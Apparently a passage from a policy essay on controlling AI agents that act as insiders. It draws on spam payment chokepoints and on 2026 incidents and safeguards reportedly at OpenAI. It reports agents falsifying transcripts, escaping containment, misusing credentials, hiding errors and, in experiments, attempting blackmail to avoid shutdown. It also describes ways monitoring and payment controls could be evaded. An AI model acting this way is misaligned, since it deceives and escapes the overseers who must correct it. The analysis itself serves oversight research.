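The Hugging Face attack supports part of that argument. The threat of a failing score changed what the agents did, but it led some of them to falsify their transcripts instead of avoiding the violation. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) raises a related worry that an AI system given a strong wish to survive, so that overseers have something to threaten, might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. Fear of prison is similarly one reason the founder pays for a protector.

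### Heirs and what agents leave behind

Human insiders grow old, so if a founder wants her children to have the money, the secret has to outlast her and someone else has to know it. A lawyer who sets up a family trust or a disappointed son can then become a witness.

An agent's run may last only hours or days, so it faces the problem of succession much sooner than a human insider does. A copy with the same instructions and notes can carry on its work, and can start while the original is still running. Neither has to trust the other more than it trusts itself, at least while their instructions agree. A newer model is more like a human heir, because its training may have given it different aims.

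Agents can also help their successors without planning to. The OpenAI agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used key material that earlier agents had left behind, and they did not need to inherit the earlier agents' goals to do so.

### What vetting can and cannot find

A spy may be a better comparison for some AI agents than a founder who steals. Many spies want access and information more than money, and stay in their jobs for years to keep that access. Governments and sensitive businesses have security procedures for such people, and Martin and Mercer try to apply these procedures to AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

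Much of the comparison between human insiders and AI systems holds up. Both vary in how much access they have, how well they hide what they do, and whether an outsider is directing them. Both also tend to accumulate permissions. When employees move to a new job, they often keep the access rights from their old job, and an AI system could do the same.

Pre-employment vetting carries over poorly to AI agents. Investigators look at a human applicant's debts, criminal record and associates, partly because a person in financial trouble is easier to bribe. Martin and Mercer find no direct equivalent for AI. Instead, they suggest examining the data a model learned from and testing its behaviour before giving it access. With enough resources, testing a language model might take only a day, while reaching a reliable judgement about a person takes far longer.

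A human thief needs to spend or hide the stolen money, which leaves traces outside the office, such as an expensive flat or an unexplained foreign account. An AI agent has no home life to investigate, so an overseer loses that evidence but can often read the agent's written reasoning.

In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer predict that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, because they can take in more information and learn better how to avoid detection. They may be right, but the evidence from 2026 is more mixed. The OpenAI agents left tens of thousands of messages, but nobody read them in time.

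Their table of security measures lists exit procedures for human staff, such as collecting keys on the last day, but none for AI. In early 2025, they thought it implausible that an AI system could keep causing harm after its removal in the way an embittered former employee can. The 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI later had to delete suggest that AI agents need exit procedures too.

They also thought an AI was unlikely to turn hostile merely because somebody planned to switch it off. In later experiments cited by Arbel and colleagues, some models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown, though under conditions that researchers had set up. These results show that the behaviour is possible but provide little evidence of how common it would be in ordinary work.

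Pistillo and colleagues found that most US government rules on insider risk refer to a person or to personnel, so the programmes built on them may not cover AI models. They want agencies to monitor these models continuously and to have a procedure for revoking their access, which seems sensible. But they also call the risk from AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one, which goes too far. A leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it, but an investigator who treats AI and human insiders alike may waste time looking for a personal financial motive in an AI system.

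### Partners, companies and copies

Fewer of these needs disappear if the agent works with people. A human partner who rents chips for it wants to be paid, keep the money and stay out of prison. He has all the founder's needs, and the police can use their usual methods to catch him. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes rules that would put more pressure on the humans around an agent, including strict liability for anyone who deploys an agent that breaks the law.

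This is a weakness for the agent, but it exposes the partner first. His arrest may reveal the rented machines, or it may only delay the agent by a few days while it finds somebody else. He may also not know whom he works for. If he thinks he is renting servers for a small start-up, he has no reason to hide anything and little to tell the police. Martin and Mercer similarly aim their advice on deterrence at people. They would try to convince outsiders that any attempt to recruit or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public.

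An AI that already ran a company would have a different advantage, because it could pay through the company's bank accounts and send the company's lawyers to court. It wouldn't need a nominee, since the company is a legal person. This objection is largely right. The AI would be in the founder's position without her shares, and it would start to have her other needs. For instance, if it bought far more chips than the company could use, it would benefit from a judge who asked only whether the purchase had a business purpose.

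Arbel and colleagues would give such companies a legal form, with human owners and AI managers. Each company could own compute, sign contracts and be taken to court. A digital certificate would show which actions were the company's. They expect these companies to respond to fines, since a fine takes away resources the AI managers need for their goals. They also expect badly run companies to go out of business.

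But a fine works only if the assets are still there when the court imposes it. Arbel and colleagues accept that an AI manager with broad permissions and different goals could expropriate the company's resources and spend them on its own projects. That would be ordinary insider expropriation, and the manager would have a use for a haven.

Copies complicate every kind of enforcement. Police have only one founder to arrest, but overseers may have to find many copies of an agent. If there are ten copies and overseers have a 90 percent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all ten is only about 35 percent. An agent that cared about its goal, and not about which copy achieved it, would lose little when one copy was stopped. It is also unclear whom to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that sends out seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models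 to speed up an internet connection. A defence contractor's network is broken into along the way, and by the time the FBI asks who did it, some of the models involved no longer exist.

The 35 percent figure holds only if the copies are independent, and they often would not be. Ten agents using one company's model all stop when that company closes the account. To avoid this, an agent would have to give each copy its own machine, credentials and way to pay. At 4,963 dollars a month each, even ten copies of the smaller model would cost almost 600,000 dollars a year.

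## Controls these needs make possible, and where they fail

A company can stop ten agents at once by closing one account, but only if somebody has noticed the agents and the company is willing to act. Most controls on AI agents depend on conditions like these, six of which largely determine whether a chokepoint is useful.

Cutting off a resource can control an actor only if the actor needs the resource and has few substitutes for it. Someone must be able to see the actor using it and tell that use from ordinary business. The cutoff must come before the actor has what it wanted. It must also do little harm to lawful users, who will otherwise press for an end to the control. Finally, whoever can cut off access must be willing to do so. A bank in a haven could meet all the other conditions and still protect the founder because its managers want her fees.

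### The banks behind spam

The six tests can be tried on spam, which is well documented. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues gathered almost a billion links from spam e-mails between August and October 2010. They used software to follow the links and group the sites by seller, then placed more than 100 orders for pills, counterfeit software and imitation luxury goods.

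One e-mail advertising Viagra shows how many businesses a sale involved. A network of hijacked computers sent the e-mail. Its link led to a web address registered in Russia, with a directory server in China and a web server in Brazil. A payment page hosted in Turkey took the card details, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money. The pills arrived ten days later from a supplier in Chennai, India.

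A defender could have tried to interrupt the sale at almost any of these points. Judging by market share alone, registrars and banks both look like good candidates. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the web addresses in the spam, and three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods.

Only the banks were hard for sellers to replace. About 900 registrars sold web addresses, some for less than a dollar, so a seller who lost one could soon buy another. Servers were even easier to find, since criminals sold access to a thousand hijacked computers in Asia for 5 to 10 dollars. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange, because few banks knowingly accepted such customers and those that did vetted them first.

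Levchenko and colleagues judge a control by what it costs the seller to replace the lost resource, plus the sales lost in the meantime. Closing an account can also cost the seller money the bank already holds. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines.

Suppose a seller takes in 100,000 dollars a week and its bank holds back 10 percent of that for 180 days. The bank eventually holds about 257,000 dollars of the seller's money. If the bank closes the account and the seller needs two weeks to find another, the seller loses 200,000 dollars in sales and possibly the 257,000 as well. If the seller loses a web address instead, it spends a few dollars and misses some minutes of sales.

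The 95 percent figure covers three kinds of goods over three months, and it depends on each seller having used the same bank for all its sites, which the test orders largely confirmed. Even so, the banks clearly stood out. In 2010, nobody with the power to cut off the sellers' payments was willing to use it. The card networks, Visa and Mastercard, could fine or expel a bank that served these sellers, but Levchenko and colleagues concluded that any such pressure was too weak to stop the trade.

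### What happened when payments were cut

Over the next two years, brand owners persuaded the card networks to act. An investigator would order a product, find out which bank had taken the payment, and complain to the network, which threatened the bank with fines. The seller's account usually disappeared within 30 days.

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 groups of sellers during this campaign. Whenever an account went out of use, they recorded what happened to their next order from the same seller.

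| Next order after an account went out of use | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

(The first column does not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

Complaints mostly pushed sellers to another bank, just as transparency agreements had pushed firms to other havens. Orders failed only slightly more often after a complaint, and pharmaceutical orders failed less often, 13 percent of the time compared with 18 percent.

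For counterfeit software, by contrast, later orders failed for 38 percent of the accounts that received complaints, compared with 18 percent of the others. Only 16 software accounts received complaints, so the percentages are rough, but the sellers' messages support them. A participant in a Russian-speaking forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for this software. A week later, someone there reported that all the sellers' programmes had closed.

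McCoy and colleagues think this campaign succeeded because one manufacturer pursued every seller and each new account a seller opened. A bank that accepted such a seller could expect a complaint almost at once. The pharmaceutical market was larger and more profitable, and its opponents had been less thorough.

Sellers responded by trying to keep investigators from completing test orders. Fourteen pharmaceutical programmes telephoned customers before taking payment. Others asked for a driving licence or a prescription, in effect a know-your-customer check. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment middlemen who shared blacklists of suspected investigators. This screening made payments harder to trace, but it also drove away real buyers. One advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through.

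Customers can also be slower than sellers to switch payment methods. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, analyzed the leaked database of vDOS, a service that attacked websites for a fee. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to do the same.

Cutting off card payments should hurt a self-funding AI agent less than it hurt the software sellers, unless the agent also depends on ordinary consumers. A spammer needed thousands of ordinary people to pay by card, whereas an agent needs only one client willing to pay in cryptocurrency and one host willing to accept it. An agent that runs on a hacked server doesn't need the host.

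Cutting off payments can also harm lawful businesses. Since PayPal stopped handling payments for legal adult content in 2003, sex workers have reported that banks and payment companies closed their accounts and seized their money without warning or any way to appeal.

### Controls inside an AI company

The table rates eight possible controls on AI agents against the six tests. The first four operate inside the company that runs the agent, and the other four operate outside it. The ratings are rough judgements for late 2026.

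| Control | Agent needs the resource | Few substitutes | Use is visible | Cut is fast | Lawful users suffer little | Holder is willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation of compute | Yes | Yes, inside the company | Large jobs only | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Credentials | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on outgoing data | To take the weights | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
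| Power to halt | Yes | Yes, inside the company | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Cloud customer checks | If it rents | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Chip tracking | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Payment freezes | If it pays | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Under orders |
| Agent identity schemes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A company that rations its chips controls something every agent on its machines needs. But rationing does little against small thefts, such as a 10-chip job that is too small to stand out from the daily variation in chip use. Lowering an employee's limit from 1,000 chips to 800 would reduce the spare capacity, leaving no room for a side job on days when she uses all 800. But it would also delay any urgent job of hers that needed 900.

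Credentials are easier to restrict without hurting lawful users. If every credential expires after an hour instead of a year, an agent that relies on stolen ones has to steal a new one 24 times a day. If monitors caught one theft in a hundred, they would have a 21 percent chance of catching the agent within a day and an 82 percent chance within a week. This calculation fails if the agent gains the power to issue credentials itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they regained administrator access.

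Limits on outgoing data, such as those Anthropic described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), mainly protect the weights, because the file is so large. If only 5 gigabytes a day can leave the machines that store a 1,000-gigabyte model, a thief needs 200 days to copy it out. The limit would not stop an agent that leaves with only its notes and instructions, which may fit in a few megabytes, and it has no effect on an agent that stays.

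The law only partly supports these internal controls. No US federal law required any of the four in late 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight, but each company chooses its own controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, covers internally deployed models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight.

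In a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of risk until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to adopt a policy of this kind. The Act also requires them to protect their most capable models against theft, but leaves the method largely to them.

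### What OpenAI changed after its incidents

OpenAI has described its internal controls in more detail than most companies. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it paused its frontier models on research machines wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

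The company then rebuilt parts of its research network. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, such as the kind its agents had used as a message board, and reduced the permissions that stay in force when nobody is using them. It also tried to ensure that an agent that broke into one machine would have to defeat another barrier to reach the internet.

In OpenAI's new monitoring system, simple detectors continuously read a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. In the June incident, staff had treated the strange activity as normal for a hacking test.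 The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the activity is harmless, somewhat like a duty of loyalty.

Actually stopping an agent takes much less time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. The system covers every research job in which a model produces output, including training runs, and stops the models if it fails. So an agent that broke into the system or switched it off would also cut off its own compute.

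Together, the targets allow about an hour between the first detected sign and the halt, of which the 35 seconds are only about 1 percent. An hour would have been enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, in which agents took up to 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator access. It would have been too slow to keep them off the internet in July, when they reached it within minutes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the system now pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet. But neither the targets nor the automatic pause helps with activity the monitors don't detect.

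The monitoring also takes compute and staff time that could go to ordinary research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it watches, so a job that needs 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more for its monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. If monitors watch 10,000 jobs a day and wrongly raise the most serious alert for one in a thousand, staff must rule out ten false alarms a day, each within half an hour. After a few weeks, they may start dismissing alerts too quickly.

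In September, one of these controls, monitoring, detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes halt work on its models even when doing so considerably sets back its own plans.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a test in which the company's strongest models tried to break through its containment. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI has since moved frontier training offline, but doesn't claim that its containment can't be breached.

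Outside testers also found problems with the monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, who had deep access to the system as it stood on 21 July. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

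This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. METR's finding may apply only to the system it tested. But without METR's report, readers would have had only OpenAI's description. By November, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI said its monitors tracked all activity by its frontier research models.

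Monitoring more of agents' activity may not be enough if that activity becomes harder to interpret. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI companies may need to slow development as monitoring becomes less reliable. The controls above rely heavily on agents' written reasoning, so they could weaken quickly if capable agents learned to plan without writing their plans down.

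### Controls outside the company

An agent that rents chips needs a provider, and providers could check who their customers are. These checks would give the police a name to start from, and perhaps a human partner to question. Their main weakness is that an agent needs only one provider that doesn't check.

If 95 percent of providers checked properly, an agent choosing at random would have to approach 20 on average to find one that did not. That is about twice as many as it takes to get an untraceable shell company, but it would not hinder an agent much. Checks at the largest providers might still hinder a closed frontier model that needed eight servers, because fewer providers have that many to rent.

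US providers had no general duty to make these checks in late 2026. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024, but no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so an American nominee could have rented chips without triggering it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require companies that host AI models, as well as those that develop them, to secure the systems they control. That would help against an agent that breaks into a host's machines, but a customer could still rent them fraudulently.

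Governments want to track chips to learn whether those sold to one country have ended up in another. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. If the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This would help find a data centre built with smuggled chips, but it would not show who was using a chip, and most chips that an agent might rent would be where they should be.

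No one can currently use the tracking to turn a chip off, either. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, has opposed remote off-switches, arguing that hackers could abuse them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad, but it does not appear to have become law. Nvidia has developed location software, but installing it is optional, and smugglers presumably would not install it.

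Payment freezes have a firmer legal basis. Banks must obey court orders and sanctions, and generally must report suspicious payments. Cryptocurrency payments don't need a bank, but many agents would probably use stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that Coinbase's payment system for agents uses them. The companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins can block an address so that nobody can spend its tokens.

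The GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, requires US stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze their tokens when they receive a lawful order. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. An agent that suspected a freeze could exchange its stablecoins for Bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer that could freeze them. It would have to make the exchange before the order arrived, and then find a supplier willing to take the new currency. So freezes may work quite well only against agents that don't expect them.

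Identity schemes for agents would let a seller see that it was dealing with an AI system and who was responsible for that system. Gong calls this "Know Your Agent", after the checks that banks make on customers. Mao and colleagues say that ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes identity checks, spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's authority. In early 2026 the standard was still a draft and had limited use, and no US law required agents to have such an identity.

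These schemes fail the first test because a control-seeking agent does not need an agent identity if it can pass for a person or use an ordinary crypto wallet. That could change if banks and large sellers started refusing payments from unidentified software.

Properly identifying an agent may not show who made each decision. Gong describes chains in which a bank delegates a task to an agent, which relies on another company's model, buys data from a third party and asks a second agent to carry out the trade. The first agent's identity shows who started the chain, but an investigator would also need records from every later step to find where something went wrong.

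Identity schemes for AI agents would put little burden on lawful users and might help them. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that 75 percent of the British financial firms they surveyed used AI, and that 55 percent of AI uses involved some automated decisions. Those firms have reasons to want proof that an agent acts within its instructions. If enough of them adopted a common scheme, an agent without an identity would at least look unusual.

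### How much criminal money gets through

Identity and payment checks have a long but poor record against money laundering. In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) calculated that authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) estimated that from 2010 to 2014, authorities in the European Union provisionally seized or froze about 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1 percent.

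If the founder faced the European average, her expected loss on $2 million would be about $22,000, less than many lawyers would charge to hide the money. Both estimates are old and depend on a guess at the total amount of criminal money, which nobody can observe. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of 20 or more to change the conclusion. The 1MDB case, in which Malaysia recovered billions, is an exception.

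The recovery rate does not measure everything that checks achieve, such as deterring some thieves and making others pay launderers large fees. Some of the gap also comes from later stages, since a bank may correctly report a payment that the police lack the staff to investigate. An AI agent could benefit from the same staff shortage if thousands of providers began reporting suspicious customers.

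Still, the rates for money may overstate how easily an agent would escape, because an agent has to keep renting and paying, and somebody could notice it in any month. If a provider had a 5 percent chance of discovering the agent each month, the agent would have a 54 percent chance of lasting a year undetected and a 16 percent chance of lasting three. A copy elsewhere could replace it but would face the same odds.

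In the spam campaign, the software manufacturer kept closing the accounts that sellers needed to earn more, and many gave up. It did not try to recover what they had already earned. This also suggests that cutting off the next month's compute would probably do more to stop an agent with running costs than seizing what is left in its wallet.

### Who holds the switch

For years, the banks that served spammers could have stopped processing their payments but had little reason to, because the sellers paid them well. The banks acted when Visa threatened to fine them, and Visa acted after brand owners and the White House pressured it. An AI company is in a similar position with its own agents, because it profits from their work and bears the cost of stopping them.

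OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached the Critical level, sets the standard for the safeguards, and decides whether they meet it. On 7 August 2026, it determined that its Astra models might have Critical hacking abilities. By November, EconoTimes reported that the company had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in that category, and OpenAI released the model the same month. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but the promise to halt did not require anyone outside the company to agree that they were.

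This does not make the company a captured judge, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards, and has paused training more than once. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that written safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it says the company is still working towards full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence. The more realistic worry is that honest staff, like the judges in SAICO's case, accept an explanation that an outsider would question.

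Disclosure has a similar weakness. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. The six incidents involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Employees can propose making an incident public, but the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement with their managers. California limits the company's choice over what to disclose by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but somebody at the company still has to recognise that an incident is critical.

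Companies have let outside investigators see a good deal, but have set the terms. OpenAI excluded safeguards from the Hugging Face inquiry, and the companies in METR's four-company study could withdraw without explanation. The October test of OpenAI's monitoring went further by examining the safeguards directly. But it described the system as it was in July, and OpenAI had changed much of it by the time METR published.

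In METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from examples withheld from the public that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers could not have discovered this from the public report. METR was able to tell them because Anthropic had let it read the internal version, which Anthropic could have refused to do.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, should bring in more outsiders. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they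 have standards to apply.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may also be lenient. In 2000, Enron's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from advising the company than from auditing it. It approved the accounts while Enron's finance chief was enriching himself through offshore entities. An AI company's auditor would be similarly tempted to be lenient if it also sold the company security services, or if the company could replace it after one critical report.

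Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an Illinois law signed in July is the first in any US state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The requirement starts in 2028, about ten months after the date by which Cotra expected hidden rogue deployments to become possible. An annual audit could also miss a deployment that began and ended between visits.

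Auditors would be more useful for checking whether the faster controls work. They could review a sample of alerts and how staff resolved them, or have somebody play a rogue agent without warning the monitoring team. They could also compare the number of running jobs with the number the halt system covers. None of this requires an auditor to be present when an agent misbehaves. But auditors can only report failures, so somebody else has to make the company fix them.

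A court may soon have that power over OpenAI. On 18 November 2026, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. If it gets one, OpenAI could no longer drop those safeguards when they became inconvenient, but the judge would still rely largely on the company's own logs to check whether it had complied.
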